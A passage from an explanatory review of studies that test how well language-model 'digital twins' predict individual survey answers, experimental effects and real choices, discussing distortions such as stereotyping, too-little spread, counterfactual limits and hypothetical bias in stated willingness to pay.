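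Both teams also trained boosted decision trees, a conventional method that learns from other people's answers to the target question and doesn't use a language model. In Park's study, the trees were 72.6% accurate on the survey questions, almost the same as the language model prompted with interview and survey answers. In Peng's, the trees learned from all the earlier answers of up to 650 people, but their average correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that the 500 answers contained little information about these outcomes, because a method trained for each outcome should have done much better if GPT-4.1 had simply failed to use the information in them. Noise in people's responses may also have contributed.

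Zhang and Ma got a similar result when they varied the information they gave their twins. The answers most closely related to a personality trait predicted it nearly as well as the complete set did, while demographic facts alone did much worse. So a few answers about the nurse's family, savings and earlier moves would probably help her twin more than hundreds about her vocabulary and taste in gambles.

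Using a better language model improves accuracy less than giving the model better information. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 raised accuracy in Park's study by 4.1 percentage points on average. The gain was about the same when the models were given demographic facts as when they were given the interview and survey answers together, so it did not come from the newer model using personal details better. In the games, the newer model had no consistent advantage.

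Four of the researchers on the interview study also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Three co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour, and the fourth owns part of it. Peng and colleagues report that Simile raised $100 million. Park and colleagues state that they designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company existed, but they made the revisions afterwards. Other academics can request the survey answers and check the simulations based on them. They can't rebuild the simulations based on interviews, because the interviews have not been released, to protect participants' privacy.

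### Five distortions and a reversed result

Twins can be wrong in ways that an average accuracy does not reveal. Peng and colleagues describe five.

The first is insufficient individuation: the twins are too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were also closer to those of a language model with no personal information (a distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). The second is stereotyping. The twins' answers were closer still to those of a model that had only demographic facts (0.132), although the twins' prompts contained hundreds of other answers.

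These distances are weaker evidence than they appear, because people's answers contain noise. Suppose a woman is equally likely to answer 4 or 6 on a seven-point scale, depending on the day. A model that always predicts 5 will be one point off every time, but no other prediction would do better on average. If people who share her demographics average 4.5, the model's prediction is half a point from the stereotype and one point from her answer, so the model would fail the test despite making the best possible prediction.

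Noise also reduces the variety of predictions that minimise squared error. Their spread equals people's spread multiplied by the correlation between the predictions and people's actual answers, so with a correlation of 0.2 they vary only a fifth as much as people do. Unless a model predicts almost perfectly, it cannot have both the right amount of variety and the smallest error for each person. Someone using twins in place of a survey sample needs the variety, but to answer a question about one nurse they need the smallest error.

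Park and colleagues ran their own versions of both tests. For 200 participants, simulations based on demographic facts matched a simulation with no personal information on 75% of answers and matched the person on only 61%, which is consistent with Peng's result. Simulations given the interview and survey answers matched the person on 73% of answers and the simulation with no personal information on 64%. The stereotyping test compared agreement with the person to agreement with a stereotype, which was a simulation given only demographic facts. Simulations based on self-written paragraphs were 15.6 percentage points closer to the stereotype, but those with interview and survey answers were 3.6 points closer to the person. Noise can't explain why the simulations with interview and survey answers were closer to the person, because it lowers agreement with people but not with another simulation.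 On questions close to the personal data, twins can evidently capture more about a person than a stereotype does.

The third distortion is representation bias. Peng's twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In the interview study, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 points when the model was given demographic facts and 2.7 points when it was given interview and survey answers. The groups also differed by 3.5 points in how consistently people repeated their own answers when retested, which may explain the remaining gap.

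The fourth is ideological bias. The answers from Peng's twins expressed more trust in others, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and less objection to algorithmic hiring than the answers from the people they represented. The twins also rated targeted advertising as less intrusive than those people did, and rated creative ideas lower when the ideas came from humans. Park's team looked for a general shift towards liberal or conservative answers and found almost none, but their test would not have detected a bias in favour of technology.

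The last is hyper-rationality. Peng's twins answered factual questions almost perfectly and did not reproduce the attraction and compromise effects, in which adding a third product changes how people choose between the first two. They reproduced the result of a well-known experiment in which people tend to keep the default option, but not the result of a new experiment on the same effect. The published result was probably in the language model's training text. If so, a twin may show a human bias because the experiment is famous, whether or not the person it models has the bias.

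Zhang and Ma found similar behaviour. People's estimates of the number of African countries usually move towards any number they have just seen, but twins based on the language model Qwen 2.5 Max correctly answered 54 in 99.95% of cases. In a scenario about accepting a vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse, but between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins did with five of the language models.

### Simulated people are too consistent

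Park's team measured eight distortions in the group as a whole. Three of them (errors in average answers, reduced spread and hyper-rationality) also appear in Peng's study. Simulations based on demographic facts differed from the people they simulated, and the last column below gives the percentage of that gap that closed when the researchers added the interview and survey answers. For example, the spread of simulated answers rose from 0.70 to 0.87 of the spread of people's own answers, which closed 0.17 of the 0.30 gap, or 57%.

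| Measure | Demographic facts | Interview and survey | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between the distributions, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
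| Share of variation along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Excess tendency to choose what earns the most money | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The fourth, fifth and sixth measures show that simulated people's opinions are too consistent with one another. For example, simulated conservatives support gun control or legal abortion less often than real ones do. A model that relies on kinds of people will produce this pattern, since it fills in missing opinions with those typical of the kind. It will also be wrong most often about people with an unusual mixture of views. The interview and survey answers reduced the problem by more than half, but the average correlation between answers to two questions was still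 nearly twice as strong as in real people.

The median share of the gap closed was 53.5%. It rose to 69% with fine-tuning on interviews and survey answers, but was only 28% with fine-tuning on demographic facts. Neither the extra information nor the fine-tuning made the simulations match people's behaviour in the games. In the trust game, people sent 68% of their money on average, while simulations prompted with interview and survey answers sent 52% and the fine-tuned model sent 90%.

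Models that predicted individuals more accurately did not always match the variation across the group more closely. Given demographic facts, GPT-4o produced answers with 94% of the spread of people's answers, compared with 70% for the more accurate Claude Opus 5.5. Part of the difference may be due to GPT-4o's answers changing more from one run to the next, since this randomness makes each prediction less accurate but makes a set of predictions look more varied.

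### Five experiments

The participants and their simulated counterparts also took part in five published experiments. These tested, for example, whether people judge a harm to be worse when it was intentional, and whether having power makes people less trusting. Simulations given interview and survey answers ranked the five treatment effects in nearly the right order by size. The correlation between simulated and real effect sizes was 0.92, although with only five experiments the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99. The simulated effects were too large, with a median of 4.9 times the effects in people.

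A model can exaggerate an effect size by making the difference between two groups too large or the spread within them too small. Park and colleagues attribute about 37% of the exaggeration to reduced spread and the rest to larger differences. The clearest case was the experiment on power and trust, which had a modest effect size of 0.33 in people. When the model was given only demographic facts, all 513 simulated participants in one group chose the same option, compared with one of the 539 in the other group. The experimental change affected nearly every simulated participant, so the simulation contained no information about which people would respond to it.

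After fine-tuning, the median effect was the right size. But the training data included other participants' responses to the same five experiments, so this does not show that the model could predict a new experiment. The model also predicted no effect in one experiment where people showed a clear effect.

The simulations did no better at finding which groups responded most. The researchers compared effects between pairs of groups, such as men and women or liberals and conservatives, in 30 cases. People showed a statistically reliable difference in two cases, about as many as chance would produce. The simulations that used interview and survey answers showed a difference in 12 cases, 11 of which showed none in the human data. Some of those 11 may be real differences that the human sample was too small to detect, but a user can't tell which. For these experiments, the middle position is too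 strong, because the networks didn't reliably predict how kinds of people differ either.

### People far from the average

A model can have a low average error and still fail for anyone unusual, because most people are near the middle of most scales. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with Facebook users who had taken a personality test. It used GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, all older than the models in the interview study. Each model received a user's posts and answered a 60-item personality questionnaire as that user. The researchers compared the resulting trait scores with the user's real ones, separately for people with low, intermediate and high scores.

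The models did best for people near the middle of a trait. For people at the extremes, they often gave scores close to the average, or did well at one end of the trait and badly at the other. A model with no information about the person would do the same. Including the posts did not consistently improve the models' answers, and adding more posts did not steadily reduce the error.

In another test, Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models each person's true trait scores instead of the posts. GPT-4's questionnaire answers then largely matched the scores, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. It could portray an unusually anxious or outgoing person when told to, so its main difficulty was recognising one from their posts. Facebook posts may reveal little about some traits, and the results might be better with current models or with interviews that ask people directly about their lives.

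Zhang and Ma found the same pull towards the middle in every task based on Twin-2K-500. The higher a person's real answer, the more the twins tended to underestimate it. Some of this is unavoidable when answers contain noise, for the same reason that good predictions vary less than people's answers do. Zhang and Ma also tried to correct the twins' answers afterwards, using real answers from part of the sample. Adjusting the predictions for each question almost removed the error in average trait scores, but hardly changed the correlations across people, because it moved everyone's predicted answer to a given question by the same amount.

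## Whether accuracy carries over to new situations

There is no record of what a person chose in a situation they have not faced, but a network may be able to learn from other people who have faced it. For example, hospitals often offer nurses more pay to move, and a network could learn from those nurses' decisions. But some situations are new to everyone, such as an untried kind of contract or the first closure of a metro line. The network then has no choices in that situation to learn from, so its accuracy depends on how well it can apply what it learned from other situations.

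Researchers test networks on situations that differ from the training data to varying degrees. The easiest test is to predict how new people will answer questions that are in the training data. Progressively harder tests use new questions, new experiments and new kinds of situation. Centaur remained more accurate than Llama when Binz and colleagues changed a task's story, structure or domain, but other networks have lost most of their advantage after smaller changes.

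### New people and new questions

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduced Chiron, an open language model fine-tuned on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. In one test, Chiron used some of a person's answers or writing to predict other answers that the researchers had withheld. Its average accuracy across 29 domains, most of them questionnaires, was 0.504. Three leading general-purpose models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) scored between 0.393 and 0.418. These comparisons don't show how much of the accuracy a model could get by predicting the most common answer.

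Most of Chiron's lead came from the 25 domains in which it had learned to predict other people's answers. There it scored 0.522, ten points above the next best model. On four questionnaires that the researchers had left out of this training, it scored 0.391, only two points above the next best. These four were not very different from the training questionnaires, many of which also asked about personality and interests. Three of the four had also supplied data for another part of Chiron's training.

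A network trained on groups' answers showed a similar pattern. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) fine-tuned a language model on more than 12 million published results from about 40 countries. Each result shows how one group, such as an age band, answered one question. Given the national result, the model predicts how the group's answers differ from it. Its error is the share of predicted answers that would have to change to match the group's real answers. The table compares both specially trained networks with the best general-purpose model in each test.

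| Test | Specially trained network | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Chiron, new people in familiar domains (accuracy) | 52.2% | 42.5% |
| Chiron, new questionnaires (accuracy) | 39.1% | 37.0% |
| European groups, new rounds of familiar surveys (error) | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| European groups, new questions (error) | 4.7% | 3.3% |

Training on human answers evidently helps most near those answers. Further away, a general-purpose model's broader knowledge can help more, as Oh and Gobet also found when they compared small and large networks. Near the training data, a neural network may be unnecessary. Most questions repeated earlier ones in the surveys fielded after the release of the model that Imam started from. On these surveys, a rule that assumed each group would differ from the national result by the same amount as last time had an error of 4.0%, compared with 4.6% for the network.

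General-purpose models can also predict average answers to questions that nobody has answered before. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote two personality questionnaires, one based on a psychiatric manual and one on an astrology textbook, and estimated the average answer to each question. The researchers then gave the questionnaires to 600 people. The estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for the psychiatric questions and 0.85 for the astrological ones. The researchers cautioned that predicting averages doesn't show that a questionnaire can measure differences between individuals.

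Predicting individual reactions to new material is harder. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* reports a test in which 27 language models predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults said they would react to 56 invented social media posts. The models were right 70.7% of the time on average, but always predicting the most frequent response would have been right about 79.3% of the time. When the researchers asked only whether people would like or dislike each post, the best models scored 0.29 on a scale where zero means no predictive ability and one means perfect prediction. The models could partly predict who would dislike a post, but predicting "like" every time would still have been right more often.

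### New experiments

A model that predicts the results of a new experiment has to predict how people's responses change when the situation changes. Answering a hypothetical question often requires the same kind of prediction. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether a higher salary would attract more nurses needs to know the treatment effect of the salary. It could use a model that predicts this effect accurately even if the model misjudges how many nurses would come at the current salary.

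Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. They gave GPT-4 the text that participants had read, the questions, and short profiles of imaginary respondents, and had it simulate how those respondents would answer. They then calculated the predicted effects by comparing the simulated answers between conditions. These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of many people.

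A language model might predict experimental results well because its training data included them. To check, Ashokkumar and colleagues looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation between predicted and actual results remained high. GPT-4 could not have reproduced those results from its training data, though that data probably included similar experiments.

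The predicted effects were also too large, by about a factor of two according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Human forecasters exaggerate too, according to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*. A constant exaggeration doesn't matter when a user only has to choose the best of several messages. To estimate the size of an effect, the user can halve the prediction, but this works only if the factor is the same in the new experiment, which nobody can check before running it. Bickley also notes that averaging the model's forecasts with people's gave better results than using either alone.

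Ashokkumar and colleagues also used 15 megastudies, large studies that each test many treatments at once, with 606 effects in total. Correlations were lower there, but still comparable to those of experts' combined forecasts. Megastudy results may be harder to predict because the treatments often share a goal, such as persuading people to get vaccinated, and differ less from each other than treatments in unrelated experiments do. In an earlier and much smaller comparison, *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.89 between GPT-4's forecasts and the real effect sizes in a single study on emotions and gender, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts.

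*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested how well language models predict the outcomes of field experiments, in which people make real decisions in everyday settings. *The AI interviewer* reports that accuracy was about 78% across 276 experiments. Accuracy varied widely, however, and *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that the model did worse on studies about gender and studies outside Western countries.

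Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) repeated scenario experiments from psychology and management with simulated participants. According to *The AI interviewer*, simulations using GPT-4 on 154 experiments reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as when higher pay attracts only nurses without children. A model that gets main effects right and interactions wrong can predict that higher pay will attract more nurses, but not which ones.

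### How too little spread inflates an effect

Cui and colleagues also found that the simulations exaggerated effects and often showed an effect where people showed none. Both errors can occur when simulated people answer too similarly, even if their average answers are exactly right. Cohen's *d* is the treatment effect divided by the spread of the answers, so too small a spread inflates it.

Suppose people's answers on a seven-point scale average 4.5 under one condition and 4.0 under another, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The effect size is 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.33. If a simulation gives the same two averages but a standard deviation of 0.5, its effect size is 1.0, three times too large. If every simulated participant in a group gives the same answer, the standard deviation is zero and the effect size has no upper limit.

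The same fault produces false positives. To decide whether a difference is statistically significant, researchers compare it with the difference that chance could produce, which depends on the spread. With n people in each of two groups, the usual test statistic is

t = d × √(n / 2)

and a value above about 2 counts as significant. Suppose the real averages differ by only 0.1, with 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1.5. Then *d* is 0.067 and *t* is 0.47, so the researchers report no effect. A simulation with the same averages and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a *d* of 0.33 and a *t* of 2.4, which is significant. Simulating more participants makes matters worse, because *t* grows with n, and simulated participants cost almost nothing.

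The simulated averages can also be too far apart, as they were in Park and colleagues' five experiments, so correcting the spread would not correct every exaggerated effect.

### Training for the right spread

One remedy is to train models on data from experiments. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments with public data. On studies left out of the training, the fine-tuned model's answers were distributed more like people's. The improvement was 36% according to the abstract, while Imam cites 26% over the original model.

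Most experimenters publish averages, standard deviations and effect sizes but not individual responses. To train on these studies as well, Ye and colleagues built synthetic respondents for Chiron. They selected as many respondents as the original study had from a pool of answers generated by several language models, then changed as few answers as possible to make the group's statistics match the published ones. All the respondents in one condition share a prompt but give different answers, so a network can fit them only by giving each option a probability that matches the share of respondents who chose it.

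Chiron learns this alongside two other objectives. One is psychological measurement, which means estimating a person's scores on 109 traits and states, such as extraversion or anxiety, from their answers or writing. The other is individual prediction, which means predicting answers withheld from the same person's record. All three objectives adjust the same added parameters, but training weights measurement errors eight times as heavily as errors in the other two. Ye and colleagues expect the measurement objective to help with new questions, because a trait inferred from one kind of evidence can be relevant to another kind.

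To illustrate this, they replaced three untidy habits in an invented person's record with orderly ones, one at a time. Chiron's prediction of how much the person would like the job activity "Maintain employee records" rose from 2.26 to 2.87, 3.57 and 4.35 on a five-point scale. The original model's prediction stayed close to 1 for the first three versions of the record, then jumped to 4.96 for the fourth. Chiron's gradual change is more plausible, but because the person was invented, there were no real answers to check it against.

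The researchers trained Chiron on 63 experiments and tested it on 15 others. Across 25 effects from eight of these, Chiron's mean absolute error in Cohen's *d* was 0.224. The three leading general-purpose models had errors between 1.254 and 3.895, and the much smaller model that Chiron was made from had an error of 0.798. Chiron predicted the direction of 38 out of 42 effects correctly, while the other models predicted between 33 and 35 correctly.

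The gap in effect-size error looks larger than the gap in direction partly because effect sizes are calculated by dividing by the spread of answers within groups. In one comparison, all three leading models gave answers with no variation within the groups, so the effect size could not be calculated. A few effects with almost no variation can greatly increase an average over 25 effects. When the researchers instead checked whether each model correctly showed which of 53 differences were statistically significant, Chiron classified 34 correctly and the other models roughly the same number. Chiron missed more real effects, whereas the others found effects almost everywhere and correctly identified at most five of the null results, compared with Chiron's 14.

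These results come from one new preprint and a small set of test experiments, all from the same psychology and management journals as the training experiments. The original studies were already published, so text about them may have been in the training data of the underlying language model and of the models used for comparison. Ye and colleagues have released the model and data, so others can test the model on unpublished experiments.

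### New kinds of situation

Economists would like to use simulated people to study changes that no experiment has tested, such as a new tax. One candidate is the decision model, a type of neural network that companies began selling in 2026. It takes a description of a situation and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without generating text. Most buyers use these models for tasks such as sorting customer requests, not for imitating people.

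*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten decision models with eight language models in three settings. The first was a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey of how American households would adjust their spending if their future earnings rose or fell by 10%. The second was a set of five economic games. The third was a field experiment in which applicants for a call-centre job chose between a standard office job and an alternative, at different wages. The alternative was either more flexible or had hours set by the employer.

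In all three settings, the four best decision models matched the distribution of people's choices more closely than the language models did. Most language models' answers to the spending questions varied so little that an even spread over the seven options would have fitted people's answers better. In the job experiment, the share of applicants who preferred to work from home rose gradually as the pay for that job improved, and the decision models reproduced this pattern. The language models tended to switch from one job to the other at a single wage, as if every applicant would switch at the same point.

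Language models were better at giving typical answers in the games. Saxena and colleagues measured this by drawing one answer from the model and one from a person and checking which was more common among people. Several models beat people on this test, which is possible because a model that always gives the most popular answer will never give the less common of the two.

Neither result shows that the models can handle a situation nobody has faced. The survey and the experiments were public before the companies trained the models, and Saxena and colleagues think the training data probably included them. The comparison with job applicants also left out the estimated 25–30% of applicants who had chosen at random. The models almost never chose at random, so they would have matched all the applicants' choices less closely.

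Imam applied his European model to a situation with no data, a planned closure of part of a metro line for several months. A transport simulation identified 1,425 simulated passengers whose journeys would take longer. Planners usually estimate the response with an elasticity, here an assumption that a 10% longer journey reduces travel by 5%. This predicts that 9.3% of the passengers would change their behaviour. Given this estimate as a starting point, the model predicted 11.8%, with a larger response among people under 40. Without a starting point, it predicted 45%, and its answers barely changed with the length of the delay.

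The 11.8% therefore depends more on the planners' formula than on anything the network learned from 12 million survey results. The closure has not happened yet, so nobody knows which figure is closest. Imam has committed to the prediction now so that he can score it after the closure. He founded the company that sells the model. He hasn't named the model's data sources, so other researchers can't reproduce it exactly.

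He did test a safeguard for unfamiliar surveys, using an earlier version of the model. On a transport company's passenger survey, the model's adjustments raised the error from 5.1% to 6.2%. The safeguard, a rule that discarded adjustments when they seemed unreliable, brought the error back to 5.1%. But the rule first needed real answers to half of the survey's questions, and no such answers exist for a situation nobody has faced.

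### Who would have switched

Even a network that predicted every experiment perfectly might not be able to predict how a change would affect a particular person. Suppose that in an experiment, 70% of people choose option A under one wording of a question and 60% choose it under another, with each person seeing only one wording. This shows that the wording matters to at least 10% of people, but the true figure could be higher.

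If a is the share of people who would choose A under both wordings, then 70% − a would choose it only under the first and 60% − a only under the second, so 130% − 2a would switch. Since a can't exceed 60%, at least 10% would switch. At most 70% can reject A under at least one wording (30% under the first plus 40% under the second), so a is at least 30% and at most 70% would switch. The table shows these two extremes and a case in which people's answers to the two wordings are unrelated.

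| | Fewest switch | Answers unrelated | Most switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A under both wordings | 60% | 42% | 30% |
| A only under the first | 10% | 28% | 40% |
| A only under the second | 0% | 18% | 30% |
| A under neither | 30% | 12% | 0% |
| Would switch | 10% | 46% | 70% |

Every column gives 70% under the first wording and 60% under the second, so a network that matches both figures exactly fits all three columns equally well. Testing more people would make the two figures more precise but would leave the range almost as wide. The uncertainty about individuals can be even wider, because anywhere from none to all of the people who rejected A under the first wording could have chosen it under the second.

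*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives a general proof that a network that predicts physical systems can't determine what a different action would have led to on the same occasion, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. The network learns from occasions on which someone took one action and saw one outcome. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whichever action is taken. If the first action led to 0.9, the second could also have led to 0.9, or it could have led to 0.1 if it reverses the order of the outcomes. The data would look the same in both cases.

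*Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can put a simulated survey respondent through both conditions and subtract one answer from the other, which they can't do with a real respondent. This gives an individual effect for every simulated person. But if the network learned from people who each saw only one condition, their choices don't determine which answer in one condition goes with which answer in the other. Two networks could match every published average and still differ on which people would change their choice between conditions. Chiron's synthetic respondents have a related limitation. Their combined statistics match real studies, but many different sets of individuals would match them equally well.

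### What narrows the range

For future or hypothetical choices, researchers can ask the same person both versions of a question. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, the same students favoured the safer bet 51% of the time when choosing between two bets and 12% of the time when pricing each one. If different students had done each task, these percentages would have shown only that preferences changed in 39% to 63% of cases. Because the same students did both, their answers show that the figure was about 46%.

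Asking people twice creates other problems, because they may remember their first answer, notice what the experiment is about, or change their answer for no apparent reason, as many did with Spicer and colleagues' repeated gambles. An experiment on wording therefore needs a comparison group that sees the same wording twice, to measure how many people would have switched anyway.

Information about people can also narrow the range without asking anyone twice. Within any group, if shares p and q choose A under the two wordings, the share who would switch lies between

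|p − q| and min(p + q, 2 − p − q)

Suppose a trait divides people into two equal groups. In one group, 95% choose A under the first wording and 90% under the second. In the other, 45% choose A under the first wording and 30% under the second. The overall figures are still 70% and 60%, but now between 5% and 15% of the first group would switch, and between 15% and 75% of the second. Overall, between 10% and 45% of people would switch. The upper limit has fallen from 70% because nearly everyone in the first group chooses A under both wordings.

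Knowing a trait can also raise the lower limit on the share of people who switch answers between wordings. If the second wording reduces the share choosing A from 90% to 50% in one group and raises it from 50% to 70% in another group of the same size, at least 30% of people must switch. Knowing the trait would also help a network predict individual choices under either wording. Interviews or earlier answers help to the extent that they move the predicted probability of choosing A closer to 0% or 100%, or reveal groups that respond in opposite directions. In the tests so far, networks have been poor at finding such groups.

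The remaining option is to assume that the second wording never makes anyone more likely to choose A. Then nobody would switch to A, and exactly 10% of people would switch away from it. This assumption may be reasonable for some changes, such as a higher salary, since few nurses would turn down a job because it paid more. It is less reasonable for a change of wording, which could attract some people and put off others.

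*Counterfactual World Models* uses a different assumption, which suits outcomes on a numerical scale. Its example is a boat that an unseen current pushes off course. The network can predict the average effect of steering differently, and the boat's actual position shows what the current did. Adding the average effect to the actual position gives an estimate of where the boat would have ended up on another heading. In four simulated physical systems, the network explained 38–46% of the variation in the true alternative outcomes without this method and 86–96% with it. The researchers could measure this because a simulator can repeat an occasion with the same current, which is impossible in the real world.

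A similar estimate for a person would add the average effect of the change to their actual rating. If someone rated an offer 8 out of 10, and raising the salary adds one point on average, the estimate for the higher salary would be 9. This is correct only if salary matters equally to everyone. The boat method fails in the same way when the hidden disturbance changes the strength of the action, as a worn motor does. People differ in how much they care about money, so their case may be closer to a worn motor than to a current.

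### A past occasion

Once a person has made a choice, nobody can observe what they would have chosen then under different conditions. Yang (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, faced this problem when he used GPT-3.5 to estimate how loans would have turned out at other interest rates. He calls accuracy on the actual loans necessary but not sufficient for using a model this way, because nobody observes the alternative outcomes.

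Suppose a nurse turned down a post while her father was ill, and we want to know whether she would have accepted it if he had been well. Among nurses like her, 70% accept such a post when their parents are well and 60% accept when a parent is ill, and the two groups are otherwise alike. Of the 40% who refuse when a parent is ill, anywhere from 25% to 100% would have accepted if their parents had been well. If a parent's illness never makes anyone more willing to move, the share is 25%, and she would probably have refused anyway. If it makes some nurses want to move, perhaps because the new hospital is closer to the family home, the share is higher, and she might well have accepted.

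## Whether answers to hypothetical questions match real choices

Much of the data used to train and test choice models consists of people's answers to questions, which may not match what they would do. Suppose 60% of nurses tell a survey that they would move for 20% more pay, but only 35% accept when a hospital makes the offer. A model that predicted the survey answers perfectly would overestimate the acceptance rate by 25 percentage points, and testing it on more survey answers wouldn't reveal the error. Asking the same nurses again two weeks later might not reveal it either, because they may misjudge themselves the same way.

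Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. They have studied it mostly with purchases and donations, because an experimenter can make these real by taking the money.

### How to find out what people would really pay

The usual experiment compares the price people say they would pay with the price they actually pay. The second figure is harder to get than it seems, because people who had to pay whatever price they named would have a reason to name less than the product was worth to them.

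*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes two procedures that remove this reason. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, each person names a maximum price, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. Anyone whose maximum is at least the drawn price has to buy the product at that price, and nobody else can buy it.

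Suppose a mug is worth $8 to someone in the lottery. If she names $10 and the experimenter draws $9, she has to pay $1 more than the mug is worth to her. If she names $6 and the experimenter draws $7, she can't buy the mug, though she would gladly have paid $7. Naming a false maximum can't lower the price, because the draw doesn't depend on her answer, so she does best by naming $8. Someone answering a hypothetical question has nothing to lose by naming $6 or $10.

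### The size of the gap

Researchers usually express hypothetical bias as a ratio. If people say they would pay $12 on average but actually pay $8, the ratio is 1.5. Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have estimated a typical ratio. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2003) included only comparisons that used the same procedure for the stated and the real price. Schmidt and Bijmolt included only consumer goods. Kanya et al. (2019) reviewed comparisons of stated and actual willingness to pay. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* updates the earlier analyses of contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what something is worth to them.

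| Analysis | Evidence | Stated price ÷ real price |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 comparisons from 28 studies | Median 1.35, mean 2.60 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 115 comparisons from 77 studies | Mean 1.21 |
| Kanya et al. | 159 comparisons from 50 papers | Mean 3.2 |
| *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* | 462 observations from 87 studies | About 2 |

A few very large ratios of hypothetical to real value can account for much of the difference between a mean and a median. In the data that Murphy and colleagues collected, people overstated the price by 35% or less in half of the comparisons, but the mean overstatement was 160%. Economists had often said that people overstate values by a factor of two or three, partly because an earlier meta-analysis found a factor of about three. Murphy and colleagues rechecked that analysis and found 16 apparent coding errors. They also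 found that two ratios, both above 25, came from a single study that used an open question for the hypothetical value but an auction for the real one, so these ratios may partly reflect the change of procedure. Removing these two from a set of 55 ratios with a mean of three would lower the mean to about 2.1.

The bias also depends on the kind of product. Schmidt and Bijmolt found a larger bias for more expensive products, which they had predicted because people answering a hypothetical question can ignore their budget. They also found a larger bias for specialty goods, which take more effort to find and compare. Their average is probably low partly because they left out public goods such as environmental protection. Fitzgerald (2026) writes in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* that people routinely overstate what they would pay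 for these goods. The bias also tends to be larger for options that people consider virtuous. Someone who says they would give to charity can feel generous, or look generous to the researcher, without giving any money.

Making the question more like a shopping trip doesn't necessarily make the answers more accurate. Many market researchers prefer to ask about price indirectly. They show people several versions of a product that differ in price and other features, ask which one they would buy, and calculate from many such choices what each person would pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that this method's bias was about 10 percentage points larger than that of direct questions, although textbooks recommend it as more accurate. A company that replaced its survey panel with digital twins would keep this error if the twins imitated the panel well.

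No single correction would work for all these cases. The ratios that Kanya et al. collected ranged from 0.7 to 11.8, and a ratio below one means people paid more than they had said they would. Dividing every stated price by two might suit some public goods, but for a consumer product with a ratio of 1.21 it would give a price about 40% too low.

### When stated and real choices agree

Hypothetical and real choices are sometimes very similar. Fitzgerald summarises a review of 36 studies that compared hypothetical with real stakes. The stakes changed the typical response on at least one measure in 26 of the studies and on none in the other ten. Another review covered 35 studies on willingness to pay. Only 16 of them found a statistically significant bias, though only two found none at all. Several recent experiments have also found no significant difference between stated and real choices on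 some measures, and some economists have begun to ask whether paying participants is worth the cost.

A difference that is not significant may still exist. Fitzgerald's main objection, though, is that people could respond differently to a change under the two conditions even if the averages matched perfectly. His example is an experiment on whether a sustainability label makes people willing to pay more for a food. The table uses invented prices to show how such an experiment could mislead.

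| | Without the label | With the label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real payment | $4.00 | $4.50 | $0.50 |
| Hypothetical payment | $4.00 | $5.50 | $1.50 |

A researcher who tested only the food without the label would find no hypothetical bias and might conclude that payment was unnecessary. Hypothetical questions would then exaggerate the effect of the label threefold. Conversely, if people overstated both prices by $1, the difference between them would still give the correct effect of the label.

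The average price in all four cells can be written as

Y = α + δS + τD + βSD

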